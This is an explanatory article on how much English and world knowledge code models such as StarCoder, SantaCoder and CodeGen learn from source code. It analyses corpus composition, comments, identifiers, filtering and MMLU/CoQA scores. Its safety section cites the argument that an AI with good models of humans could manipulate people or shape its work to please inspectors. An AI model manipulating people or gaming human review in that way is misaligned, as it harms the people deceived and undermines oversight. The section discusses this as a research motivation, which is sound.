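# English, commonsense and world knowledge in language models trained from scratch on source code

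## What is a code model trained from scratch, and how is its English tested?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. A code model is a language model trained mainly on source code, the text in which programmers write software, and people use it mostly to complete or write programs. Source code contains a lot of English because programmers explain their work in comments, give parts of a program English names and write the messages that users will read. A code model can therefore learn some English even without ordinary prose in its training data. Researchers have tested code models on tasks that don't involve programming, including logic puzzles and questions about whether two sentences mean the same thing.

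A short function in the programming language Python shows where the English sits:

```python
def nights_until_frost(lows):
    """Return how many nights pass before the first frost."""
    # temperatures are in Celsius, tonight comes first
    for night, low in enumerate(lows):
        if low < 0:
            return night
    raise ValueError("No frost in this forecast")
```

The line that begins with # is a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The sentence in triple quotation marks is a docstring, which describes the function. `nights_until_frost`, `lows` and `night` are identifiers, names that the programmer chose. The error message is a string literal, text that the program uses as data. Without these four elements, little English would remain beyond fixed keywords such as `return` and `if`. The function also contains a fact about the world, because it links frost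 to temperatures below zero Celsius.

### Random weights or a text model as the starting point

In pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model predicts the next token in a text billions of times. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text.

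That formula applies to code and English alike. To predict the last word of the docstring above, a model must put some probability on "frost", and the function's name one line earlier makes this easier. In *CodeGen*, their report on a family of Salesforce code models, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) suggest that comments next to the code they describe teach a model to connect English with programs. They call this signal weak and noisy because only some files have such comments, and many comments are inaccurate or misplaced.

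In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical Inference Performance?*, Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024) describe two main ways to make a code model, training from scratch and continued pretraining. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so any English it can handle comes from its training corpus. In continued pretraining, developers take an existing model, often one trained on ordinary text, and train it further on code, so a good English score may reflect the earlier training instead.

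Codex, an OpenAI model whose descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, was trained on text before code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) started from models of the GPT-3 family and trained them on Python files. GPT-3 could already handle English, so Codex's English is not evidence of what a model learns from code, although the title might suggest otherwise. Chen and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that starting from a text model sped up training but gave no better results than starting from scratch. However, they were building a system to write Python and judged it by that, so their finding doesn't show how starting from scratch would have affected its English.

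Meta's Code Llama began as the general text model Llama 2. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Code Llama* that, for the same training budget, starting from Llama 2 worked better than training the same architecture only on code. This result and the apparently contrary one from Codex can both hold if starting from text mainly saves time and a large enough code corpus makes up the difference. The researchers also kept a little ordinary prose in Code Llama's later training to preserve its skill with natural language, so the model had English text to learn from at both stages.

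Neither CodeGen-Multi nor CodeGen-Mono was trained from scratch on code, though their names may suggest otherwise. Nijkamp and colleagues first trained CodeGen-NL from random weights on The Pile, an 825 GiB collection of mostly English text that is 7.6% code. They used its weights to initialise CodeGen-Multi, which they trained on six programming languages, and then used CodeGen-Multi's weights to initialise CodeGen-Mono, which they trained on Python. "Mono" describes only this last stage, so CodeGen-Mono is not a single-language model.

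This limits what a comparison with CodeGen can prove. If a model trained from scratch on code matches CodeGen-Multi on an English test, then a model can reach that score without first being trained on English. The match would not show that a model learns English as well from code as from The Pile, because the later training on code may have erased some of what CodeGen-NL had learned. Rozière and colleagues took a precaution against such a loss, which suggests that they thought it a real risk.

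### How much prose is in the training data?

A model trained from a random start has no English from an earlier model, but its code corpus can still include prose, and the labels in the literature don't reliably show how much. Rozière and colleagues, for example, list StarCoder among models "trained on code only", but Markdown files and issue discussions alone account for about 17% of its training mix, according to the data tables in Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), *StarCoder*.

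Models trained on source files in only one programming language should have the least prose in their training data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) gives CodeParrot as an example. Uchiyama and colleagues trained ten such models, each on a different language, though they did not filter the files thoroughly enough to guarantee that nothing else got in. One of the ten languages is HTML, the format of web pages, and a web page can consist almost entirely of ordinary sentences, so the HTML model may have been trained on far more prose than the others.

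SantaCoder was trained on source files in Python, Java and JavaScript. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues built it within BigCode, an open scientific collaboration on code models, and described it in *SantaCoder* (2023). According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), the natural language in its training data appears only in comments, docstrings and identifiers. That list should also include string literals, which are part of any ordinary source file.

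StarCoder, BigCode's larger successor, was also trained on repository text, the prose that programmers store beside their code. This includes Markdown documentation, messages that explain changes, notebooks that alternate between text and code, and issues, which are discussion threads about bugs and requests. Nothing in a plain source file is quite like an issue thread, where people converse in everyday sentences. Most published results under the name StarCoder concern either StarCoderBase, which was trained on the whole mixture, or StarCoder itself, which is StarCoderBase trained on a further 35 billion tokens of Python.

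Later developers often added general prose on purpose. The models in *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025) started from random weights, but a tenth of their training data was web text and Wikipedia, a recipe that the paper attributes to "recent code models". The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens that combines source code with web text, general knowledge and mathematics. High English scores from such models would not be surprising, because they were trained on general prose. Some developers still train on code alone for experiments. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) trained small models from scratch on code to measure the quality of its code data before using the data in a much larger system.

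The table lists the main models from least prose to most, with the text-first models at the end.

| Model | Starting weights | Training data from there on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten single-language models | Random | About 200 million tokens of one language, three passes | Uchiyama and colleagues |
| SantaCoder | Random | 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript files before final filtering | Ben Allal and colleagues |
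| StarCoderBase | Random | 1 trillion tokens of source files and repository text | Li and colleagues |
| Models of 1 and 8 billion parameters | Random | 90% code, 8% web text, 2% Wikipedia | *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* |
| Codex | GPT-3 family | 159 GB of Python files | Chen and colleagues |
| CodeGen-Multi | CodeGen-NL | Code in six languages | Nijkamp and colleagues |
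| CodeGen-Mono | CodeGen-Multi | Python | Nijkamp and colleagues |
| Code Llama (7 to 34 billion parameters) | Llama 2 | 500 billion tokens: 85% code, 8% prose about code, 7% ordinary prose | Rozière and colleagues |

The order reflects the kind of data, and ranking by amount could give a different order. Ben Allal and colleagues trained SantaCoder's base version on 118 billion tokens, roughly 200 times what Uchiyama and colleagues used for each of their small models. In a corpus of that size, even a small share of comments contains a lot of English.

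### Four kinds of English test

Tests of **reasoning on supplied facts** give the model a set of facts and ask for a conclusion. An example is "Anna put the keys in the drawer. Anna went to the garden. Where are the keys?" The test set bAbI consists of simple puzzles like this, with one-word answers. Formal Logic Deduction, or FLD, is harder. It supplies a list of statements and a hypothesis, and the model has to output PROVED, DISPROVED or UNKNOWN. The statements are deliberately odd (one sample concerns something that is not "a kind of a chap" and does not "detour"), so world knowledge doesn't help. Uchiyama and colleagues chose both tests because they thought neither needs commonsense or world knowledge. That seems right for FLD, but puzzles like Anna's seem to need a little commonsense, because the reader has to assume that the keys stay in the drawer after Anna leaves.

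**Reading comprehension** tests also supply the answer, but within a passage of natural prose. A passage might report that a ferry company added an evening sailing in May while engineers repaired the bridge, and the question might be why the company did so. The logic is easy, so the difficulty lies in the vocabulary, the sentence structure and working out what refers to what.

**Commonsense** tests depend on unstated everyday expectations about objects, events and people. A typical item could read: "Lena left the ice cream on a sunny windowsill. An hour later it had (a) melted, (b) frozen harder, (c) caught fire, (d) grown." The item does not include the fact that ice cream melts in the sun.

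**World knowledge** tests require facts that the question does not supply and that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as which country has Nairobi as its capital.

These differences affect what a score can show about code. A program is a chain of definitions and consequences, so a model trained on code with hardly any English in it might still gain some skill at following supplied facts. But a model can name the capital of Kenya only if it appeared somewhere in the files, perhaps in a list of countries for a drop-down menu. Commonsense falls between the two, since programmers rarely have a reason to write down that ice cream melts.

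### Few-shot prompting and the chance level

A newly pretrained model continues text, and a question in its training data is not always followed by an answer. Evaluators therefore use few-shot prompting. They put a few solved examples before the question, in the same format, so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation. This does not change the model's weights. Uchiyama and colleagues, for example, gave their models three solved examples before each question.

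The score must then be compared with the chance level, which is what random choice among the allowed answers would achieve on average. This is 25% with four choices and 50% with two. A model that scores 34% on a four-choice test is 9 percentage points above chance. If it can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, which equals 0.34 when k = 0.12. On this simple account, the model can answer about one question in eight without guessing. The same 34% would be less than a point above chance on a three-choice test and far below chance on a two-choice one.

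The length of the test also matters. Over 100 four-choice questions, a random guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a score of 34% could still be luck. Over 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is 1.4 points, and luck is no longer a plausible explanation for the same score.

A model can also score below chance by failing to give an allowed answer. This happened on FLD, which has three possible answers, so chance is about a third if each is equally common. The model that Uchiyama and colleagues trained on Python scored 34%, while the one trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, scored zero. In the sample outputs, the FineWeb model either kept going after its answer and repeated the instructions, or gave a word that was not among the options. Uchiyama and colleagues acknowledge that even the best FLD results were almost at chance. The 34-point gap is therefore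 good evidence that the Python model could copy an answer format, but hardly any evidence that it could do logic. Some evaluators avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each allowed answer, so that every question gets a valid choice.

### Why the question matters for AI safety

Some safety researchers would like to build advanced AI that contains no detailed model of human beings. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue that a system with a good psychological model of people is better placed to manipulate them. Its work is also harder to check, because a design that looks good to a human inspector may have been fitted to the inspector's taste. A later proposal, STEM AI, is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to use transparency tools to confirm that it considers nothing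 else. Kumar and Garrabrant doubted that information about people could be excluded completely, since even abstract puzzles carry some about their designers. Existing code models offer a way to measure how much gets through, because their developers restricted the data to a technical subject and English tests can detect part of what the models learned beyond it. Commonsense about people is the most relevant part, since a model could know every capital city and still be unable to deceive anyone. However, source code is a much looser restriction than STEM AI would impose, because programmers write comments and error messages for other people to read.

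## How much English does a corpus of source code contain?

BigCode published the make-up of StarCoder's training data, so it is possible to estimate how much English the model received. The data came from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed files from GitHub, where many programmers store and share their projects. The first version, described in *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022), was 3.1 terabytes. HTML took up 746 GB of that, more than any programming language, and Markdown another 165 GB. The collection therefore contained a lot of prose before anyone decided whether to include prose in a code model's training data.

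### Repository text in StarCoder's data

Li and colleagues selected 86 languages and formats from a later version of The Stack, removed duplicates and low-quality files, and added issues, commits and notebooks. A commit is a recorded change to a project, with a short message from the programmer who made it. The table below lists the sources with the most prose. They sampled most sources in proportion to their volume, so each source's share of the data is roughly its share of the 1 trillion training tokens.

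| Source | Share of the data | Tokens in a run of 1 trillion | What accompanies the prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 9.8% | 98 billion | Code samples, links, tables |
| GitHub issues | 7.1% | 71 billion | Error logs, code excerpts |
| Commits | 4.2% | 42 billion | The code before and after the change |
| HTML | 3.8% | 38 billion | Tags and scripts |
| Notebooks | 1.7% | 17 billion | Code and its output |

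Li and colleagues estimate that natural language makes up "roughly 20%" of StarCoderBase's training tokens. They count Markdown, issues, notebooks and HTML, which add up to 22.4%. They leave out commits, presumably because a commit usually pairs a message of a line or two with much more code. By their count, the model trained on 200 to 224 billion tokens of natural language, though some of these are tags, logs and code samples.

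Much of this was repetition. Li and colleagues describe 35 billion tokens of Python as roughly two passes through 60 GB of files, or about 3.5 bytes per token. At that rate, the whole corpus of a little under 800 GB contains about 225 billion tokens, and a training run of 1 trillion tokens goes through it more than four times. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) supports this estimate, putting the successor corpus at about 900 billion tokens and calling that a fourfold increase. StarCoderBase therefore had about 50 billion tokens of distinct repository text and web pages.

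The four sources in StarCoderBase's training data that Li and colleagues count as natural language come to 172 GB, compared with about 800 GB of text other than code in The Pile, the collection used to train CodeGen-NL and the general text model GPT-NeoX. Counting repeated passes, StarCoderBase was trained on nearly as much prose as a single pass through The Pile would provide. Repeated text is probably less useful than new text, however, since Kocetkov and colleagues found that small models wrote better Python when near-copies of files were removed from their training data. StarCoderBase's prose also covers a much narrower range of subjects, because people write Markdown files and issues mainly about software. Its failures on English tests might therefore come from a shortage of text about subjects such as geography or family life, but are unlikely to come from a shortage of English overall.

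Later models in the series are harder to use as evidence. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a raw collection of 67.5 terabytes, which the developers reduced to a training set of more than 900 billion tokens. According to *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), the new corpus also includes pull requests (discussions of proposed changes), code documentation, and natural-language datasets on mathematics and reasoning. The 2025 survey calls The Stack v2 the current industry standard, so many recent code models were probably trained on even more English than StarCoderBase.

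### What one function could teach

The English inside source files is harder to measure because it is mixed in with the code. This invented function sends a condolence card:

```python
def send_condolence_card(mourner, deceased):
    """Post a card to someone whose relative or friend has died."""
    # no jokes, and don't ask about the will
    card = Card(picture="lilies", music=False)
    card.write(f"Dear {mourner.first_name}, I was so sorry "
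               f"to hear about {deceased.first_name}.")
    if mourner.lost_spouse:
        card.write("Please let me cook for you one evening.")
    card.post_to(mourner.address)
```

Predicting the function's name takes some knowledge of which words go together. After `send_condolence_`, a model should give a high probability to `card` or `letter` and a low one to `invoice`. The two parameters, `mourner` and `deceased`, appear near "condolence", so training on this line strengthens the link between three words from the same situation.

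The docstring comes close to a dictionary definition, since it describes when people send such a card without repeating the word "condolence". A model that learns to predict "died" at the end therefore takes a small step towards the meaning of "condolence". The sentence also contains some grammar, since "whose" refers back to "someone", and "relative or friend" takes "has" instead of "have".

The comment contains a social expectation. A model that predicts "will" at the end of it has to treat the word as the noun for the legal document, and `deceased` two lines earlier makes that reading more likely. But nothing in the file explains that asking about the inheritance would look greedy, so a model could learn that jokes and wills don't belong in condolence cards without learning how the mourner would feel.

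The string literals contain the only sentences addressed to the grieving person. "I was so sorry to hear about" is a set phrase in the first person, which is uncommon in documentation. The string `"lilies"` reflects the association people in many countries make between lilies and funerals. In `lost_spouse`, "lost" means that the spouse has died, not that they can't be found, and the next line offers to cook. A human reader can work out that a newly widowed person may be eating alone. From this example, a model can learn only that the loss and the offer occurred together.

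If a programmer deleted the comment and the docstring and renamed the function to `f` throughout, the computer would still post the same card. In *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*, Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues describe code as having two channels. The formal channel specifies what the computer does, and the natural-language channel, made of identifiers and comments, helps people understand the code. String literals don't fit neatly into either channel, because the computer has to reproduce them exactly but their content is often meant for a person.

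Few real functions contain this much about human life, and the example shows only what a model could learn in principle. Researchers have tested what comments and identifiers each contribute by deleting the comments or renaming the identifiers. A later section covers these experiments.

### How much of a source file is comment?

Song, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Code Needs Comments*, measured comments in StarCoder's data. They divided the number of characters in comments by the number in the whole file, ignoring blanks. The average over ten programming languages was 16.7%. Python had the highest share, 21.9%, followed by Java with 19.2%, while PHP and TypeScript had the lowest, 12.1% each. The Python figure appears to include docstrings, because their method treats text in triple quotation marks as comments.

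They also removed every comment from the Python files, which shrank the Python data from 20.8 to 16.7 billion tokens, so comments made up about a fifth of the tokens as well as of the characters.

The ten languages account for 56% of StarCoder's training data, so their comments alone make up about 9% of the whole, nearly as much as Markdown. Li and colleagues' estimate of roughly 20% does not include these comments. With them added, close to a third of the data is natural language or text that surrounds it, not counting identifiers.

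But much of this text is unlike the English in a book. Matskevich and Gordon (2022), in *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models*, studied comments from popular Python projects and caution that research often assumes, without much evidence, that comments are mostly proper English sentences. They found structures in comments that other kinds of text lack. A comment may list a function's parameters, contain disabled code, or repeat a licence. Removing duplicate files does little to reduce the repeated licences, because different files can open with the same licence text. The amount of varied prose is therefore smaller than the character counts suggest.

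Comment shares may change as programmers upload more AI-written code. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) found that, in its baseline condition, comments made up an average of 0.6% of the tokens in code from GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and 39.5% in code from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Future corpora could therefore contain much more or much less English than StarCoder's, depending partly on which assistants programmers use.

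### Identifiers and the words inside them

Identifiers take up even more space than comments. In *Concise and consistent naming*, Deissenboeck and Pizka (2006) found that identifiers made up 33% of the tokens and 71.5% of the characters in Eclipse, a large programming environment written in Java. Tokens here are whole names, keywords and symbols, not the pieces that a language model uses. Literals, which include numbers as well as strings, made up only 3% of the characters.

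Their count has no category for comments, so the 71.5% is a share of the remaining code. If Eclipse's names are typical, combining this figure with the 19.2% that Song and colleagues found for Java comments implies that identifiers make up about 58% of the non-blank characters in a Java file, and identifiers and comments together more than three quarters. Eclipse is only one project, and other languages differ. Shape of Code's *Identifier names chosen to hold the same information* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, reports a study of C programs in which identifiers made up about 40% of the non-blank characters and comments 31%.

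Such figures exaggerate how much English a model can learn from names. A programmer may use the same name fifty times in one file, but the model learns most of what it can from the first few uses. After the first occurrence, it can often predict the name by copying it, which requires no knowledge of what the words mean.

Programmers usually build identifiers by joining English words or abbreviations with underscores or capital letters. Shape of Code describes an experiment in which Dror Feitelson and colleagues asked 334 students and professional developers to name variables from descriptions. For a variable that records whether a lift's doors are open, 22 people chose `door_state`, 14 chose `is_door_open` and 12 chose `is_open`. Participants produced an average of 53 different names for each of 21 such questions.

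Names like these contain some English grammar. In `door_state` the main noun comes last, as it does in "door handle", and `is_door_open` has the word order of an English yes-or-no question. But programmers tend to leave out articles, and a name seldom contains a whole sentence. Even two adjectives in a row are rare, occurring in about 0.1% of identifiers according to Shape of Code, so names offer few chances to learn that English speakers say "big red" rather than "red big".

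The meanings are also less reliable than those in ordinary prose. Deissenboeck and Pizka found that programmers use `file` both for an open file and for its name, and that the same program may call an account number `accountNumber` in one place and `number` in another. Some names carry no meaning, such as their example of a function called `p` that computes permutations. A model trained on that function could connect `p` with the code but not with the English word "permutation".

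### Which human languages?

*Is This Code Written in English?* (Pawelka and Jürgens, 2015) reports that most comments and identifiers are in English, but notes that researchers lacked data on companies' private code. Programmers who speak another language at home also often use English. In a naming experiment by Feitelson's group, described by Shape of Code, only 14 of the 2,017 answers from Hebrew speakers contained Hebrew characters. A few others spelled Hebrew words in the Latin alphabet, such as `pinuksUsed`, from the word for "benefit".

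Human languages other than English also get into the data. Li and colleagues report that SantaCoder, whose training data included no repository text, solved 28% of the Python tasks with Japanese instructions in ODEX, a programming test, and 37% of those with Russian instructions. Its score with English instructions was 38%. These scores suggest that the comments and strings in the three programming languages it was trained on included some Japanese and Russian. They don't measure its ability in either language, because the tasks differ from one language to another and a model may get some answers from the code around an instruction.

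### How filters decide the amount of English

Developers filter the code they download before training on it, and their filters can raise or lower the proportion of English. To select well-documented code for SantaCoder, Ben Allal and colleagues measured the ratio of comment characters to code characters in each file. About 20% of the Python and Java files and 45% of the JavaScript files had no comments. They dropped files with a ratio below 1%, and also those above 80%, which they judged to be of poor quality. This removed a fifth of the data by volume, including about 30% of the JavaScript.

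Most of the discarded text was uncommented code, so the filter must have raised the share of English in what was left. If SantaCoder's files resembled those that Song and colleagues measured, comments made up about a fifth of the filtered data. The final model was trained on 236 billion tokens, so 45 to 50 billion of them would have been comments and docstrings, including repeats. By the same estimate, Uchiyama and colleagues' small Python model was trained on about 130 million tokens of comments, less than 1/300 of SantaCoder's total.

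StarCoder's developers describe no such filter on comments, and their filtering removed less than 3% of the Java data. For HTML, however, they kept only files in which visible text made up at least 20% of the code and was at least 100 characters long. The HTML data fell from 147 GB to 29 GB. The remaining files had a higher share of readable text, although tags and scripts could still make up four fifths of a page.

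The cuts to JSON and YAML probably mattered more for world knowledge than for English. Programmers use these two formats for settings and data, such as lists of countries or tables of opening hours. After deduplication, Li and colleagues had 338 GB of JSON for StarCoder, more than their Python, Java and JavaScript combined. They kept only files of 50 to 5,000 characters that were more than half alphabetic, which removed 98% of the volume, and then sampled the rest as if it amounted to 1 GB. They gave YAML the same weight. They wanted the model to learn the formats without using computing power to memorise the contents.

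The upper limit would have excluded many lists of facts. A JSON entry that pairs Kenya with Nairobi takes about 43 characters, so a list of some 195 countries and their capitals would exceed 8,000 characters and be excluded. The same list in a JavaScript file could have stayed in. Whether StarCoder was trained on a given fact may therefore have depended on the type of file that contained it.

For StarCoder, Li and colleagues tried to keep GitHub issues that were conversations between people. They deleted very short issues and the automatic text that email programs add to replies, and they excluded comments by bots, which made up 17% of all events. They also used a language-identification program to remove issues that weren't in English, because the tool for finding personal names, needed to protect privacy, would not have been accurate enough otherwise. StarCoder's most conversational text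 is thus almost entirely English. They mention no such rule for Markdown, where other languages could remain.

### Personal names in code files

To build the tool that finds names, Li and colleagues paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark personal information in 12,000 excerpts of about 50 lines each from code files. The annotators marked 22,950 items, of which 5,900 were people's names. More than half of the names were in licence headers, where programmers usually identify themselves on purpose. Another 318 were placeholders, such as an invented customer in an example. The annotators also found about 10,000 email addresses and 598 passwords.

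These counts don't show how common names are in code generally, because only 5,100 of the files were chosen at random. The researchers picked the other 7,100 because automatic tools had detected keys, email addresses or similar items in them, and a file with an email address is more likely than most to contain the address owner's name.

The researchers then trained a detection model on the annotated files. In tests it found 97% of the names, and 86% of what it flagged as names were correct. They ran it over the training data and replaced the names, email addresses, passwords and keys it found with placeholders. The model could not reliably distinguish licence headers from other text, so they treated names in those headers like any others. To limit false alarms, they accepted only names that contained a space, so "Ada Lovelace" could be replaced but "Lovelace" on its own would stay.

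In the issues, each participant's username was replaced with a number that stayed the same throughout the conversation. A model could still track who was answering whom, and how one person reacted to another, without learning who they were. That pattern of exchange is probably more useful than the names for learning everyday knowledge about people.

The loss of names may matter more for world knowledge. If the detector treated public figures like everyone else, it would have removed many full names of presidents, authors and scientists from strings and documentation, and with them the answers to some factual questions. SantaCoder's data still contained full names that StarCoder's developers tried to remove, because Ben Allal and colleagues replaced email addresses, IP addresses and secret keys but left names for later work.

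## How much world knowledge do released code models show?

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared StarCoder with general text models on two English tests, one of knowledge and one of reading comprehension. StarCoderBase showed a little knowledge, scoring 34.2% on the first test, where guessing gives 25%. It did better on the second, which asks questions about a given passage. All the models compared are now old, and current ones score far higher. The results are still useful because BigCode published what StarCoderBase's training data contained, so researchers can investigate where the knowledge came from.

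### Two tests from 2023

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, the social sciences, science and mathematics. A typical question could be "Which treaty ended the Thirty Years' War?", with the options Utrecht, Westphalia, Tordesillas and Versailles. Each prompt to the models contained five solved questions before the new one.

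CoQA (Conversational Question Answering) tests a model with a passage and a series of connected questions about it. "Who repaired the bridge?" might be followed by "How long did they take?", and the model has to work out who "they" are. It answers in its own words, and the F1 score measures how much those words overlap with a human's answer. If p is the share of the model's words that appear in the human answer, and r is the share of the human's words that appear in the model's answer, then F1 = 2pr/(p + r). For the human answer "three weeks" and the model's answer "about three weeks", p is 2/3 and r is 1, so F1 is 0.8. Li and colleagues ran this test zero-shot, which means they gave the model no solved examples.

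The comparison included GPT-NeoX and two sizes of LLaMA, the family of general text models that preceded Llama 2.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | MMLU | Points above chance | CoQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi | 16 billion | The Pile, then code | 27.8% | 2.8 | 0.59 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | The Pile | 32.9% | 7.9 | 0.73 |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | As StarCoderBase, then Python | 33.9% | 8.9 | 0.67 |
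| StarCoderBase | 15.5 billion | Source files and repository text | 34.2% | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | Mostly web text | 35.1% | 10.1 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | Mostly web text | 46.9% | 21.9 | 0.73 |

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, these scores mean that StarCoderBase knew about 12% of the answers, LLaMA-13B 29% and CodeGen-Multi 4%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so StarCoderBase's 9.2 points above chance can't be due to luck.

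Small gaps between models are less meaningful, because a model can gain points by handling the multiple-choice format better. While developing a coding model at JetBrains, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*) trained a model with and without an extra component that predicts one token further ahead. The component raised the MMLU score by 3.6 points but lowered the score by 0.4 points on a variant labelled "cont.", which presumably scores the text of each answer instead of its letter. If the component had helped the model learn facts, both scores should have gone up. StarCoderBase leads GPT-NeoX by 1.3 points and trails LLaMA-7B by 0.9, so I'd call the three models roughly equal on MMLU.

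### Reading and knowledge compared

LLaMA-13B is the most informative comparison because it is close to StarCoderBase in size and in number of training tokens (about 1 trillion). StarCoderBase reached 92% of LLaMA-13B's score on CoQA but only 42% of LLaMA-13B's margin above chance on MMLU. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because CoQA has no fixed chance level, but the difference is large.

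StarCoderBase came closer to a text model in reading (CoQA) than in knowledge (MMLU) only when that model scored high on MMLU. LLaMA-7B was slightly ahead of StarCoderBase on both tests. GPT-NeoX matched LLaMA-13B on CoQA but scored slightly below StarCoderBase on MMLU, which shows that a model can do well on a reading test and still answer few MMLU questions correctly.

StarCoderBase probably does better in reading because code and repository text give practice in the skills CoQA requires. To predict code, a model has to keep track of names defined many lines earlier, which resembles working out who "they" are. In GitHub issues, people ask questions about an error log or a piece of code and others reply. A model can apply these skills to a passage on any subject, but practicing them doesn't teach it facts such as which treaty ended the Thirty Years' War. This explanation is plausible but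 untested, since Li and colleagues did not train a second model without the issues to see whether its CoQA score fell.

### Could computing questions explain the score?

StarCoderBase may have earned some of its MMLU points on subjects that programmers write about, but computing alone can't account for all of its gain over chance if every subject counts equally. Only four of the 57 subjects are about computing: high-school computer science, college computer science, computer security and machine learning. A model that got full marks on these four and guessed on the rest would score 4/57 × 75 = 5.3 points above chance, while StarCoderBase scored 9.2 above. Li and colleagues report only one average per model, so we can't tell from their results which subjects the points came from.

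To earn all 9.2 points in the roughly 18 science, mathematics and computing subjects, StarCoderBase would have needed to average about 54% in them. That is well above LLaMA-13B's overall average of 46.9%, so it's more likely that some points came from subjects such as law, history or medicine.

Some of those points may not come from knowing facts, though. A model with decent English can sometimes reject an option because it doesn't fit the wording of the question, so the 12% estimate above includes some answers that the model partly worked out from the language.

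### Did code teach the facts?

StarCoderBase trained mostly on code and still scored higher on MMLU than GPT-NeoX and CodeGen-Multi, which both trained on The Pile. This doesn't establish that code teaches facts better than prose does, because about a fifth of StarCoderBase's training tokens were natural language, and it could have learned the facts entirely from those. GPT-NeoX also trained on only about half as many tokens in total.

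CodeGen-Multi's low score is probably due more to its later training on code than to The Pile. GPT-NeoX, which was trained only on The Pile, scores 5.1 points higher than CodeGen-Multi on MMLU and 0.14 higher on CoQA. The later training may therefore have weakened CodeGen-Multi's English, though GPT-NeoX's larger size may also have helped. Comparing CodeGen-Multi with CodeGen-NL, the model before that training, would have been a more direct test, but Li and colleagues didn't include CodeGen-NL.

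StarCoder and StarCoderBase make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in StarCoder's extra training on Python. That training left the CoQA score unchanged and lowered the MMLU score by a negligible 0.3 points, so it brought no measurable gain in knowledge. This is weak evidence about code in general, however, because the extra training added only 3.5% to the original number of training tokens and reused Python files that StarCoderBase had already trained on.

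The gap between StarCoderBase and LLaMA-13B is stronger evidence that code is a poor source of general facts. LLaMA-13B scored 12.7 points higher on MMLU with a similar number of training tokens and slightly fewer parameters. But model size can have about as large an effect. LLaMA-13B scored 11.8 points higher than LLaMA-7B, which was trained on the same data. StarCoderBase scored about the same as LLaMA-7B, a text model half its size.

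The models' training data also differs in quality. Meta selected web text for a general model, while BigCode selected files for a programming model. Their tokenizers and architectures differ too. The comparison therefore cannot show the effect of replacing some of a model's training prose with code while changing nothing else. It also cannot separate what StarCoderBase learned from source files from what it learned from Markdown and issues. That would require training models with and without the prose. Experiments of this kind, covered in a later section, found less knowledge in models trained on 100% code.

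### The text that StarCoder2 added

StarCoder2 can't answer the question either, because its developers added ordinary reference works to the training data. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* lists the size of each source in the 913 billion distinct tokens used to train the largest model.

| Source | Tokens | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | 30.3 billion | 7B and 15B |
| OpenWebMath (web pages about mathematics) | 14.4 billion | 7B and 15B |
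| Stack Overflow (questions and answers about programming) | 10.3 billion | 3B, 7B and 15B |
| English Wikipedia | 6.1 billion | 7B and 15B |

Together, these sources make up less than 7% of the largest model's data, and Wikipedia makes up 0.7%. But Wikipedia contains direct answers to many factual questions. The developers trained the largest model on its data about four and a half times over, which included roughly 27 billion tokens of Wikipedia text in total.

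The 3B model is therefore the better choice for studying what a model learns from code and the text around it. The developers left Wikipedia, the preprints and OpenWebMath out of its data because they expected a small model to do better with a less varied mix. It still trained on Stack Overflow and on documentation, which included free programming books. The report's introduction lists tests of programming, mathematics, security, bias and toxicity, but not MMLU or CoQA.

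If a repository in the training data contains MMLU questions, a model's score could rise without any gain in general knowledge. StarCoder2's developers removed material from five benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP, APPS, GSM8K and DS-1000), all of which test programming or mathematics, but they don't mention removing MMLU questions. Checking the training data for these questions would help in interpreting the MMLU scores of these models.

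### Knowledge scores in 2025 and 2026

Seed-Coder, an 8-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, is a better recent test of what a specialised model knows. According to *Seed-Coder* (2025), its developers trained it on 6 trillion tokens and left out general web data. The first trillion tokens were web pages about code and mathematics, so the training data still included a lot of English. The developers also used a language model to score source files for quality, partly on whether they had a reasonable amount of comments.

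The web pages may have brought some general prose into the training data. To find pages about code, the developers used a classifier that caught 99% of the relevant pages in a validation set, but only 45% of the pages it flagged were relevant. A language model then scored the pages for quality, which probably removed many of the irrelevant ones. It gave high scores to both documentation and online shops and lower scores to forums, so the developers adjusted the thresholds for each type of site.

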